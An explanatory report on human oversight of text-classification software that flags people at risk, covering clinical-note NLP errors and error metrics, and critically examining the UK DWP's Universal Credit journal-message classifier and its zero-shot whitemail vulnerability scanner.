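# Human oversight of automated analytics on unstructured clinical and programme data

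## How free text becomes an alert, and where people check it

Human oversight of automated text analytics means that people monitor software that scans written records, judge its output, and can step in when it goes wrong. The records are unstructured data, meaning free text such as notes, letters and messages rather than coded fields such as a date of birth. *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* (Novoa-Laurentiev, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that unstructured data make up over 80% of health and biomedical information. Public services and aid programmes also gather programme data, the messages, case notes and feedback that accumulate as staff serve people. Few organisations could pay anyone to reread all of it, so many use natural language processing (NLP), software methods for extracting information from text or classifying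 it, to identify people who may be at risk. Britain's benefits department, for instance, scans claimants' messages and letters.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" only when it improves the system's decisions rather than being a formality. Whether a person can improve those decisions depends a good deal on where in the process they are involved and what information they receive.

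### From a nursing note to a phone call

Take an invented case. A community nurse visits a woman of 81 and types:

> Seen at home. Denies dizziness. Daughter found her on kitchen floor Tues. Mother broke hip after a fall. Frame in hall, not used.

The nurse's employer runs software that looks for patients at risk of falling, so that a falls team can ring them.

The first step is capture, because software can only process text that reaches the data store it draws on, so it misses notes kept on paper. Electronic notes can also be hard to retrieve. When Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues tried one tool in three American health systems, two of the record systems kept many notes in database fields that usually require a certified analyst to query.

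A cleaning program then splits the note into sentences. It may also expand abbreviations or remove names and addresses (redaction). Some pipelines do much more at this stage. The one in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* resolves abbreviations, translates German notes into English and links the words to a standard medical vocabulary before it classifies any patients. Each of these steps can lose meaning. For example, a redaction tool that mistook "Frame" for a surname would delete the note's mention of the walking frame.

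The next step is classification, which gives a score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Managers have set the threshold at 0.50, so the system flags the patient's record. The flag triggers an alert, which is a message in the falls team's worklist. The action is a physiotherapist's phone call to the patient. Flags and alerts can fail separately, since the system can flag a record without alerting anyone, and staff can leave an alert unopened.

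The word "fall" in this note refers only to the patient's mother, while the evidence that the patient herself fell is the mention of the kitchen floor. A crude program could correctly flag the patient because of her mother's fall, and nobody would discover the defect from the result.

### Three ways to classify a text

The oldest method uses word patterns. People list phrases and give each a weight, say three points for "fall" and two for "unsteady", and the software adds up the points. Other pattern systems use conditions instead of weights. Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues built a tool that looks for symptoms of blood clots and counts a symptom such as swelling only if a relevant part of the body is mentioned with it. Patterns can also handle context. The ConText rules, as *ContextD* describes them, start from a condition such as "viral infection" and search the same sentence for trigger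 phrases. "No signs of" before the condition, or "is ruled out" after it, marks it as negated. Other triggers mark it as past, or as someone else's. Staff can trace every flag to a phrase, which is partly why Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues preferred rules to more complex models. But someone has to anticipate the wording. In their first round of testing, half of the symptoms the tool reported were wrong, and they went through 26 rounds of testing and repair.

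To build a trained classifier, people label examples and a program learns from them to tell the labels apart. A simple classifier, such as logistic regression, learns a weight for each word, so it resembles the pattern list with weights fitted to data. Larger ones, such as BERT-type models, also use the surrounding words. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, trained BERT-type models on up to 4,200 radiology reports to tell real findings from negated ones. The best reached an F1-score of 0.982 to 0.985. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops with false flags or missed cases.) Labelling takes most of the work, and performance may drop when doctors change how they write.

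A large language model (LLM), trained on very large amounts of text, needs only an instruction, such as "Does this note suggest that the patient has fallen or may fall? Answer yes or no." On the radiology task, GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974 with ten worked examples in its instruction, close behind the trained models, at about two US cents a report. Results were much weaker on a broader task in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) tested 46 older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on whether each of 380 hospital notes showed each of 29 conditions, and the best F1-scores were a little over 0.72. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison of the two scores, but the results suggest that a good score on one narrow question should not be assumed to hold for another.

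LLMs also sometimes give no usable answer, which the other methods mostly avoid. About 4% of the responses that Mukherjee and colleagues collected were missing, rising to 65% for the worst model. Researchers can drop these blanks from the main count, but a live service needs a rule for them, because if a blank counts as "no flag", nobody is alerted to check that patient.

### Why free text misleads software

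Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MedError*, ran four clinical text tools over 4,237 notes from three hospital systems and classified 1,187 errors by hand, of which 707 were false detections and 480 were misses. The three most common classes were negation, exclusion and implied inference. An example of implied inference is "Found her on kitchen floor", which a reader would understand as a fall but a search for "fall" would miss. LLMs can also miss implied information. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, the model sometimes missed diabetes when the doctor had written only that the patient took metformin, a diabetes drug. The word "fall" also led to false detections by Liu and colleagues' tools, because it has several meanings.

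Negation is common in clinical writing because clinicians record what they have ruled out. A program that searches for "dissection" will also flag "no evidence of dissection". Weng and colleagues work in a hospital group where certain words in a radiology report trigger highlighting or a pager message, and they cite a figure of up to 40% false positives among highlighted terms. Misspellings cause further errors. In the blood-clot study, one clinician typed that a patient "deneis" shortness of breath, and because the rule searched for "denies", the tool recorded a symptom that the patient did not have. Some negations are hard for people to interpret too. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, which used notes from Japanese primary care, an LLM had trouble with "Diarrhea, nausea negative", and the researchers thought experts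 would struggle to agree on whether that patient had diarrhoea.

Typos hurt some LLMs much more than others. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports that, in tests on non-medical text, typos lowered one small model's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and another's, of about the same size, by 25.9. Accuracy on clean text did not predict the loss. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a single run with one set of typos, but the difference is a good reason to test models on messages as people really type them.

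Mentions of family history can lead software to attribute a relative's illness to the patient. In the Portuguese notes, one patient denied any heart disease in the family and then mentioned a grandfather's heart attack, and constructions like that produced false positives. Abbreviations can also be ambiguous. *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* points out that "MR" can stand for mister, mitral regurgitation (a leaking heart valve) or modified release (a kind of tablet). Human reviewers may not resolve the ambiguity correctly either. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* cites a Sydney study in which up to 47% of general practitioners misread common abbreviations in hospital letters.

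Copied text may be the hardest of these to catch, because the sentence is clear but out of date. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million clinical notes duplicated earlier documentation. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked the copied passages in 173 notes by trainee doctors in one intensive care unit and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One doctor had carried forward "No new imaging" from two days before, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours. The reviewer found such errors by comparing the notes with drug charts, radiology reports and signed orders. Someone who checks a flag by opening the same note will read the same outdated sentence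 and agree with the software.

### Counting the errors

Checking whether software is right requires a reference label, a human judgement that is treated as the truth but can be wrong. *irAE-GPT* reports a second review of notes in which LLMs had supposedly invented a drug side effect. About 8% of these "false positives" were real side effects that the human annotators had missed.

Suppose the falls software scores 1,000 notes, and 50 of them concern patients who really are at risk.

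| | Truly at risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The usual measures come straight from the table:

- Prevalence = truly positive ÷ all records = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%
- Recall = true positives flagged ÷ all true positives = 40 ÷ 50 = 80% (medical papers call it sensitivity)
- Specificity = true negatives left unflagged ÷ all true negatives = 855 ÷ 950 = 90%
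- Precision = true positives flagged ÷ all flagged = 40 ÷ 135 = 30% (medical papers call it positive predictive value)

F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.43 here. Accuracy, the share of all notes that the software gets right, is 89.5%, lower than the 95% that software would score if it never flagged anybody.

Recall of 80% and specificity of 90% look respectable, and yet seven flags in ten are false. The cause is prevalence:

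precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the software's recall and specificity stay the same, its precision is 89% on a test set in which half of the notes are positive, but about 7% where one note in a hundred is positive. Balanced test sets are fairly common. Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues, for example, had each outside hospital test on 250 sentences with a symptom and 250 without. Such a set is a fair way to compare tools, but its precision figure doesn't predict how many false alerts a clinic will get.

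Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might catch 47 of the 50 patients but raise 285 false flags instead of 95. An extreme case is one tiny model in Mukherjee and colleagues' test, which had 100% recall and 15% precision, the same scores as answering "yes" to every question.

### Where a person can stand

Staff can read every record and treat the flag as a second opinion. In the example, they could catch all 95 false flags and all ten missed patients. This saves no reading time, and it works only while staff keep reading the unflagged notes with the same care.

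Reading only the flagged notes is much less work, at 135 notes instead of 1,000, and reviewers can throw out the false flags. But even skilled reviewers cannot catch the ten missed patients, because they never see the notes that the software didn't flag. Managers can therefore use the reviewers' decisions to calculate precision, but not recall.

Measuring recall requires a random sample of the notes the system did not flag. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, with 10% as its example, and including negative outcomes as well as positive ones. A 10% sample of the 865 unflagged notes would be about 86 notes. It would contain one of the ten missed patients on average, and none about a third of the time. Sampling can therefore estimate how much the software misses if someone keeps it up for long enough,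 but it does very little for patients outside the sample.

In some organisations, people review only the exceptions. The system processes clear cases and refers doubtful ones to a person, perhaps those that score between 0.40 and 0.60. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that should refer a case to a human when income records conflict. This approach catches borderline errors but misses confident ones. If the kitchen-floor note scored 0.05 because it matched no known pattern, it would not be referred. The EDPS describes as flawed the assumption that systems will refer unusual cases, since they often assess their own limits poorly.

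Finally, the system may send the letter or change the record without anyone checking first. Errors then emerge through complaints, appeals or later audits. Someone who gets a baffling letter may well complain, but a person the software missed gets nothing and has no reason to suspect an error.

Reviewers can combine these arrangements by reading every flagged record and a regular sample of unflagged ones. They can then identify individual false alarms and estimate the rate of missed cases.

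### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Even a reviewer at the right point in the process may not check the flags. Reviewing 135 flags at five minutes a note takes more than eleven hours, and a reviewer with less time will look for shortcuts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it did not flag. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm. Omission errors are the threat to the read-everything arrangement, because reviewers can start to assume that an unflagged note is safe. The EDPS considers a decision automated in effect, regardless of who signed it, if the reviewer accepted the output mainly because a machine produced it.

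Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many alerts of little value. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) said the concept was poorly defined and separated two possible mechanisms. Overload occurs when the work of telling useful alerts from useless ones wears people down, and desensitisation occurs when people have seen the same alert too often. Low prevalence makes both more likely. The EDPS checklist treats a system that needs frequent human correction as unfit for use, which is sensible where the system makes the decision itself. A screening tool that only asks someone to look is harder to judge, because finding 40 patients may justify 95 unnecessary reviews, provided the reviewer is still paying attention by the hundredth review.

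Managers often rely on the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* puts it at over 90% for drug-allergy alerts. A high rate alone does not prove alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* argues that a clinician may dismiss an alert because it is a duplicate or a known exception. Managers learn more if they also track response times, the reasons staff give, and what happened to the patients afterwards.

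## Messages from Universal Credit claimants flagged for risk of harm

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, deal with the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) largely through an online account. The account has a journal where claimants and staff write to each other, mainly about job searches, appointments and payments. Claimants occasionally write that they have no food in the house or are thinking of suicide, and DWP uses software to bring such messages to a case manager's attention sooner. DWP's official transparency record, *Urgent Journal Messages*, published in October 2025, reports the software's precision and recall. Readers can use these figures to estimate how many false flags and misses to expect among the roughly two million messages it scans each month.

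### From a message to a red flag

The software is a logistic regression that searches each message with regular expressions, which are patterns that can match several forms of a word or phrase. The learned weights of the terms it finds, plus a constant, add up to a sum *s*, which the model converts to a probability:

probability that the message is urgent = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

This example is invented because the record leaves out the real terms, weights and threshold. Suppose the constant is −5, "can't cope" has a weight of 2.8 and "eviction" has a weight of 1.5. A message with both phrases has *s* = −0.7 and a probability of 0.33. A second message that also contains "tonight", with a weight of 1.2, has a probability of 0.62. At a threshold of 0.50, only the second message would be flagged.

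DWP considered large language models but currently uses a simpler model, whose limitations it partly acknowledges. Its analysts prepared the data by removing punctuation, emojis, very rare words and stop words, which are common words such as "the". Removing rare words would also remove many misspellings, and DWP lists non-standard spelling as a risk. The word "not" may have been removed too, since standard lists of stop words often include it, but DWP doesn't say which list it used. The model also scores each message alone, without the claimant's earlier messages or circumstances. DWP accepts that this causes some inaccuracy because it limits how much sensitive information the department processes.

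A flagged message appears in red on the case manager's dashboard. Case managers check the dashboard periodically, decide what to do about each message, and can remove the software's flags or add their own. Previously, specialist staff flagged messages by hand, which took over 24 hours. The software removes that delay, but a flagged message still has to wait until the case manager checks the dashboard.

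For messages about suicide or self-harm, DWP's *Suicide or self-harm* gives staff a "Six Point Plan". The case manager brings in a colleague, tries to reach the claimant, and asks where they are and whether they have already hurt themselves. Depending on the answers, staff direct the claimant to the NHS 111 helpline or call the emergency services, then record and review the incident. If nobody can reach the claimant, a team leader may suggest a home visit. This takes at least two people and possibly several hours, so it matters a good deal how many flags are real.

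### Flags and misses at scale

For 2024, DWP reports a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7%. About 15 in every 100 flagged messages were therefore truly urgent, and the software found about four in five of the urgent messages. Together, the two figures give the number of flags for each urgent message, whether or not the software caught it:

flags ÷ urgent messages = recall ÷ precision = 0.797 ÷ 0.153 = 5.2

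Calculating monthly totals from this requires knowing what share of messages is urgent, which DWP doesn't give. The table shows rounded totals for two guesses at that share.

| Per month, out of 2 million messages | If 1% are urgent | If 0.1% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 104,000 | 10,400 |
| Flagged rightly | 15,900 | 1,600 |
| Flagged wrongly | 88,000 | 8,800 |
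| Urgent but missed | 4,100 | 400 |
| Urgent share of the unflagged messages | 1 in 470 | 1 in 4,900 |

DWP could settle most of this uncertainty by also publishing how many flags the software raises each month. Dividing that number by 5.2 gives the monthly number of urgent messages. If the software raised 50,000 flags a month, about 9,600 messages would be urgent, and the software would miss about 1,900 of them.

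The data used to build the model can't show what share of all messages are urgent, because the developers chose how many non-urgent messages to include. They used 53,635 urgent messages and a random sample of 5,354,268 non-urgent ones, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Urgent messages make up 0.99% of that total. There are 99.8 non-urgent messages for every urgent one, so close to 100 that the developers probably chose the ratio in advance.

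That choice could affect the published precision. The words "during 2024" suggest that DWP measured precision on live messages, but the department doesn't explain how. If the figure came from the test set instead, it implies that the software wrongly flags about 4.4% of non-urgent messages. In a live service where only 0.1% of messages are urgent, the same software would have a precision of under 2%.

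DWP says low precision is to be expected for such a rare outcome. Assuming the 15.3% figure is right, this is a fair defence of a tool that only changes the reading order. If 1% of messages are urgent, case managers who open the red messages first reach 80% of the urgent ones after reading about 5% of all messages. A false flag adds little reading, because they are supposed to read the message anyway. But alert fatigue is still a risk, because five or six ordinary messages are flagged red for every urgent one.

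The monitoring arrangements are harder to defend. DWP says a dashboard tracks the model's accuracy and precision, and the team can retrain the model if either becomes unacceptable. DWP does not mention recall, although someone must have calculated it for 2024. A team that watched only accuracy and precision could mistake a fall in recall for an improvement. Suppose claimants' wording changed and recall fell by half while precision stayed the same. In the 1% case, the software would miss about 12,000 urgent messages a month instead of 4,100, but accuracy would rise from 95.4% to 97.2% because the software would also raise about 44,000 fewer false flags.

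### Urgent messages without the keywords

A more basic problem with the recall figure is that the specialist staff who labelled the training data did not look at every message. DWP explains that they flagged only messages containing particular keywords, so some urgent messages without those words may count as non-urgent in the data.

A claimant might write, "My sister's having the dog. You won't need to bother with my claim after Friday." A careful reader would want to ring this person. If none of the words was on the list, nobody would have flagged the message, and it could have ended up among the 5.35 million "non-urgent" examples. The model would then learn to treat similar wording as non-urgent.

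The same labels distort the test. In a hypothetical set of 100 urgent messages, 80 contain a keyword and 20 do not. The model catches 64 of the 80 and 4 of the 20. Its true recall is 68 ÷ 100 = 68%, but its recall against the staff labels, which count only the 80 as urgent, is 64 ÷ 80 = 80%. The labels don't count the 16 missed messages without keywords as errors, and they count the 4 caught ones as false flags, which can make precision look worse than it is.

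How much this lowers the real recall depends on how many urgent messages lack the keywords, which can't be determined from the labels. Even if only one in a thousand of the messages labelled non-urgent were really urgent, the development data would contain about 5,350 such mislabelled messages, a tenth of the number labelled urgent.

The 2024 figures may instead come from the flags that case managers add and remove in their daily work. This would be an improvement, since case managers aren't restricted to a keyword list. But an urgent message that the software missed would be counted only if a case manager noticed it and added a flag, rather than just ringing the claimant. With either method, 79.7% is more likely to be too high than too low.

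### Testing the unflagged messages

A direct test would be to draw a random sample of unflagged messages and have specialist staff read all of them, without a keyword filter. The readers shouldn't see the model's scores, which might influence them, and ideally two people would judge each message separately. They should read the messages on the day they arrive, because any urgent ones will need a response.

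Suppose that they read 3,000 unflagged messages and find nothing urgent. It would be wrong to conclude that the software misses nothing, but the result does put a limit on the miss rate. If a share *p* of all unflagged messages is urgent, the chance of finding none in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

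For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". With 3,000 messages, the bound is 0.1%.

In the 1% case, about 1.9 million messages a month are unflagged, so a rate of up to one in a thousand means that up to 1,900 of them could be urgent. With 15,900 correct flags, recall would be at least 89%, which would be very good. In the 0.1% case, the software makes only 1,600 correct flags and could miss about 2,000 urgent messages, so recall could be as low as 44%. A sample of 3,000 would also be more likely than not to contain no misses in this case, even if the software performed exactly as DWP reports. To lower the upper bound to 400 misses a month, staff would need to read about 15,000 unflagged messages without finding an urgent one. At a minute a message, that would take 250 hours, compared with 50 hours for the smaller sample.

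If the readers find urgent messages, they can estimate the miss rate instead of only setting an upper limit on it. Six urgent messages in 3,000, about what the 1% case predicts, would suggest roughly 3,800 misses a month, with a 95% range of about 1,400 to 8,300. Recall could then be anywhere between 66% and 92%. Pooling samples from several months would narrow these ranges. Staff could also read extra messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. They would still need a random sample of the low scores, because the message about the dog would probably score close to zero.

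The model's only input is the text of journal messages, so a sample of those messages can't reveal risks that claimants disclose elsewhere. Claimants also type free text into "to-dos", the online tasks that DWP sets them. DWP's *Advanced Customer Support*, which summarises serious cases the department reviewed in 2023–24, includes one in which staff had no process for passing on suicidal thoughts that a claimant had written in a to-do. DWP agreed to consider whether its systems could detect such statements automatically, but the outcomes it lists for that case don't include a detection tool.

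It is also unclear whether the software reads all of those messages. DWP says it covers every message that case managers receive, but DWP's staff guidance, *Journal messaging*, says the category a claimant picks determines who gets the message, and "Message my work coach" sends it to a work coach, not a case manager. The same guidance tells staff that worrying messages should be flagged automatically, which suggests that the software covers work coaches' messages too.

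Both partners in a joint claim can see everything in its journal, so a claimant who is afraid of their partner has good reason not to write about it there. Some claimants manage their claim by phone and have no journal. DWP's *Use of journal for broadcast communication* puts their number at about 200,000. Some of their calls go through a different filter. The Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants* (2025) reports that a DWP director told MPs a "word screen" ran on 40% of the department's calls.

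### How long a missed message waits

DWP says staff still review unflagged messages in the ordinary way and will reply to any that the software missed. PublicTechnology, a trade news site, also reported that case managers read every message, flagged or not. If so, a miss only makes the claimant wait longer, by the difference between how long staff take to reach a red message and an ordinary one.

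This is a good argument, because a tool whose staff also see unflagged messages is much safer than one whose staff see only the flagged ones. But its strength depends on how long the wait is. Two extra days may not matter much to someone with a rent problem, but they could matter more than anything else in the process to someone in immediate danger.

MPs have asked DWP about this delay at least three times. The ministers' answers, all titled *Universal Credit*, used almost identical wording (Sharma, 2019; Quince, 2019; Rutley, 2022). The ministers said that staff receive a notification in real time when a claimant writes and monitor entries daily, and that not every entry needs a response. None gave a response time, though Rutley's questioner had asked for the average in days, hours and minutes.

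Daily monitoring, if it happens everywhere, would keep most delays to about a working day, but delays over weekends would be longer. Claimants can write at any time, but the DWP guidance tells staff to make them aware that nobody will reply outside office hours. The software may flag a message within seconds on Friday night, but the claimant could still wait until Monday for a reply. A small team on duty at weekends would shorten that wait in a way that a better model could not.

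*How to deal with problems with your universal credit*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, warns that advisers sometimes don't respond to journal messages. It recommends writing again after two or three days and then phoning. The guide doesn't measure response times, but its advice suggests that staff don't always answer within a day.

DWP's own case reviews describe failures at each stage after a message arrives. The department carries out these reviews when, for example, a claimant has died or suffered serious harm and the department's actions may have contributed. In one case from the 2021–22 edition of DWP's *Advanced Customer Support*, staff did not reply to a journal message. The 2022–23 edition describes a claimant who asked for support in the journal and got no reply, and another whose weekend message went unanswered until the next working day. A third claimant wrote that their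 mental health had got worse, and staff were late in requesting a safeguarding visit. In 2023–24, DWP found that staff had failed to take appropriate action when a claimant wrote that they were suicidal.

These cases can't show how often messages are missed. There were only 47 completed reviews in 2022–23 and 87 the year after, across all benefits, and DWP selected the cases because something terrible had happened. Some or all of the events may also have happened before the software was in use, and a red flag might have prevented a few of them. The cases do show that "staff will reply" describes what should happen, and that this has not always happened for people at serious risk. After another 2023–24 case, in which claimants had no notice that staff reply only in business hours, DWP commissioned work on an automatic response to messages containing trigger words, which would not have needed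 a case manager. The outcome it later reported was that the journal now displays its opening hours.

Automation bias is an obvious danger, because case managers may read a message less carefully if it has no flag. DWP tells staff that if a worrying message hasn't been flagged automatically, they must highlight the risk themselves. That instruction is right but hard to follow. By the estimates above, a case manager would read between about 470 and 4,900 unflagged messages for each urgent one, knowing that software had already checked them all. The published figures don't show whether automation bias occurs, but it would help to compare the urgent messages that specialist readers found in the random sample with what case managers did about them.

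DWP could test its answer by publishing the time from a message's arrival to a person first opening it, separately for flagged and unflagged messages. An average would not be enough, because it could hide long waits. Even if staff opened 95% of unflagged messages within a day, in the 1% case about 200 of the 4,100 missed messages each month would still wait more than a day.

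## Letters to the UK benefits department scanned for vulnerability

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs software over its "whitemail", meaning any post that isn't one of its own forms, to find people who may need urgent help. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, DWP's transparency record from November 2025, puts the volume at about 25,000 documents a day. DWP has published precision and recall for its journal software but not for the letter scanner, so outsiders have to judge the scanner by how DWP tested it and how the same model performs on other texts.

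### From an envelope to a daily list

Developers, mostly from the consultancy Accenture, built the scanner in the Garage, a joint unit with DWP. In slides about the unit's work, Lianne Anderton, a delivery lead there, said whitemail came to eight million items a year and warned that the most vulnerable claimants might not get help in time.

After the post is scanned, software converts typed or handwritten words into text and redacts personal details. A classifier then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and financial hardship. Flagged letters go on a daily list that gives a document number and a theme but no name. An analytics team assesses the list and passes cases to the office that handles the person's benefit or to a specialist support team. Staff there can open the original scan and decide whether to act.

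If the scanner doesn't flag a letter, a second classifier gives it one of nine routine labels, such as "change of address", so that staff can route it. DWP describes the scanner as an addition to ordinary casework, so staff should still read whatever it misses, as with the journal messages. But they may read a letter less carefully once it carries a routine label.

DWP says it redacts personal details and protected characteristics so that the software doesn't analyse them. It's unclear how this works in practice, because disability is a protected characteristic in British equality law and mental health is one of the themes the scanner looks for. Presumably the software leaves most mentions of illness in place, since removing them would delete the evidence it is meant to find, but DWP doesn't explain how it decides what to remove.

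### Classification without labelled examples

Unlike DWP's journal software, the letter scanner did not need messages labelled by staff, because it uses zero-shot classification, which sorts texts into categories that the model did not learn from labelled examples. Facebook's AI researchers trained DWP's model, BART-large-MNLI, on pairs of sentences. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", such a model should classify "A man is making music" as entailment (it follows), "The stage is empty" as contradiction (it conflicts), and "The man is famous" as neutral (it may or may not be true).

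*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) described how to use this ability to classify text. The text is the first half of the pair, and each label, rewritten as a statement, is the second. The label applies if the text entails the statement.

Suppose a claimant writes this letter by hand:

> Please note my new address, c/o my sister, 14 Mill Lane. Do not write to the old house. He opens everything and I don't want him knowing where me and the boys are. Sorry about the writing, my wrist is still bad from that night.

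Assume that the software transcribes the handwriting correctly and redacts only the address. The developers have written a statement for each kind of vulnerability, such as "This letter is about domestic abuse". The model processes the letter with one statement at a time and produces a number for entailment, *E*, and another for contradiction, *C*. A common method ignores the neutral result and calculates:

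score = e^*E* ÷ (e^*E* + e^*C*)

With invented values for three of the eight statements, this gives:

| "This letter is about ..." | *E* | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| domestic abuse | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| financial hardship | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| self-harm | −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The letter goes on the daily list under domestic abuse if the threshold is 0.60, but not if it is 0.75. In that case, the second classifier would probably label it "change of address", which is accurate but would not help the claimant. The letter might also score lower if the statement were worded "This letter is about domestic violence", because she never describes an attack. DWP says its developers adjusted both the thresholds and the synonyms for each label.

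### The same model on other texts

Zero-shot classification takes little computing time. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested ways of classifying Reddit users' responses to misinformation, and the zero-shot model BART-MNLI took 0.05 seconds per prediction. At that speed, one machine could check 25,000 letters against eight statements in under three hours. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* describes BART-MNLI as the strongest practical zero-shot option for the Reddit task, although models trained on labelled examples did better.

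Newer models have overtaken BART-large-MNLI on broader tests. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 datasets, and BART-large-MNLI had an average F1-score of 0.51, against 0.72 for the best model. It scored 0.84 on sentiment, mostly in reviews, but only 0.37 on topics, which are closer to DWP's use of the model.

Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test in *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition*. They gave BART-MNLI 324 sentences from Reddit posts and asked which of nine symptoms of depression each one concerned. It was right 40% of the time, while a classifier they trained on labelled sentences reached 93%. BART-MNLI found 77% of the sentences about suicidal thoughts and never applied that label wrongly, but it found only 1.5% of those about worthlessness or guilt.

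These figures can't serve as estimates of recall for DWP's scanner, because it works on whole letters and doesn't have to choose a single theme. But the difference between symptoms shows that a model can work fairly well on suicide, which people often name directly, and miss nearly everything on another theme. DWP would need to measure recall separately for each of its eight themes to find out whether its scanner has the same problem.

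Li and colleagues also tested whether the model could distinguish sentences that showed a symptom from those that only mentioned or denied it. Of the sentences it marked as showing a sleep problem, 42% did not show one. Anderton's slides demonstrate this distinction with an AI-generated letter that praises efforts to reduce homelessness. The sample result that seems to belong to the letter correctly gives homelessness as the topic and "No" for vulnerability. But the letter is fluent and sticks to one subject, so it is an easy test.

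### Fifteen out of fifteen

Before deployment, the developers tested the tools on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. DWP says the developers made sure the model performed "without failure" on the test data.

Suppose that the scanner flagged all 15 synthetic letters about domestic abuse. If its true recall is *r*, the chance of a perfect result is *r*^15. A scanner that misses one letter in ten would pass about a fifth of the time. Setting *r*^15 = 0.05 gives the lowest recall that is reasonably consistent with the result:

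*r* = 0.05^(1/15) = 0.82

A perfect score therefore shows that the software works from end to end and that the statement for this theme is at least somewhat effective, since a scanner with a recall of 1.5% would almost certainly have failed. But the result is consistent with a scanner that misses up to 18 of every 100 such letters.

Even this limit is valid only if the test letters resembled real ones and nobody had adjusted the scanner to fit them. Neither seems safe to assume. The developers tested the model on the same documents they used to set its thresholds and synonyms, so they may have kept adjusting it until it made no mistakes. An independent test would need letters that were not used for tuning.

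The synthetic letters for the scanner were based on dummy letters from DWP's team for vulnerable customers. Someone writing a letter to illustrate domestic abuse will usually make abuse its subject, but the woman at her sister's house was writing about her address. Real letters may also cover several problems or be hard to decipher, and two are too few to represent eight themes.

DWP had a good reason to develop the scanner on synthetic text, because claimants' letters contain highly sensitive information. But that sensitivity doesn't explain why DWP tested the scanner on so few real letters before launch. Its staff read such letters every day, and a few staff members could have labelled several hundred letters inside the department's own systems.

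The 15 letters about each vulnerability also can't be used to measure how often the scanner flags ordinary post. Suppose the developers also ran it on 15 documents for each of the nine routine labels, and it flagged none of the 135. By the same calculation, it could still wrongly flag up to 2.2% of ordinary letters, or about 550 a day.

### Reviewing only the list

Daily review after launch would soon have exposed a problem of that size. DWP says staff checked the scanner's outputs by hand every day and adjusted the thresholds, which improved precision. It doesn't say how recall changed, and reviewers can't measure recall if they see only flagged letters.

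Imagine that 250 of a day's 25,000 letters come from people who need urgent help:

| Threshold | Flagged | Flagged rightly | Precision | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 50 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 100 | 60% |

After the change, the analytics team has 150 fewer false flags to deal with, but another 50 people a day are waiting in the ordinary queues, including the woman whose letter scored 0.69. Staff who adjust thresholds only in response to the errors they can see will tend to make the scanner miss more people.

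DWP could read a random sample of unflagged letters, as with the journal messages, to estimate how many the scanner should have flagged. It could also ask caseworkers to report the document number whenever they open a routine letter and find someone in danger. These reports would show the developers what kind of wording the scanner misses, but they would not give a recall figure because they depend on what caseworkers notice. DWP says user feedback shapes the tool but does not say whether that feedback includes missed letters.

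The department also says its reviews identified "no key risk" at any stage. That is hard to accept, because the software looks for people who may be suicidal, and missing them is a key risk even if it happens rarely. Mel Stride, then work and pensions secretary, told an audience that the technology "massively outperforms human beings", The Big Issue reported. This is plausible for speed, but DWP has published no comparison of accuracy for the letter scanner, though it has for other software. A later version of Anderton's slides reports that a language model raised the accuracy of matching claimants' medical conditions from 35% to 87%, but gives no figure for the scanner.

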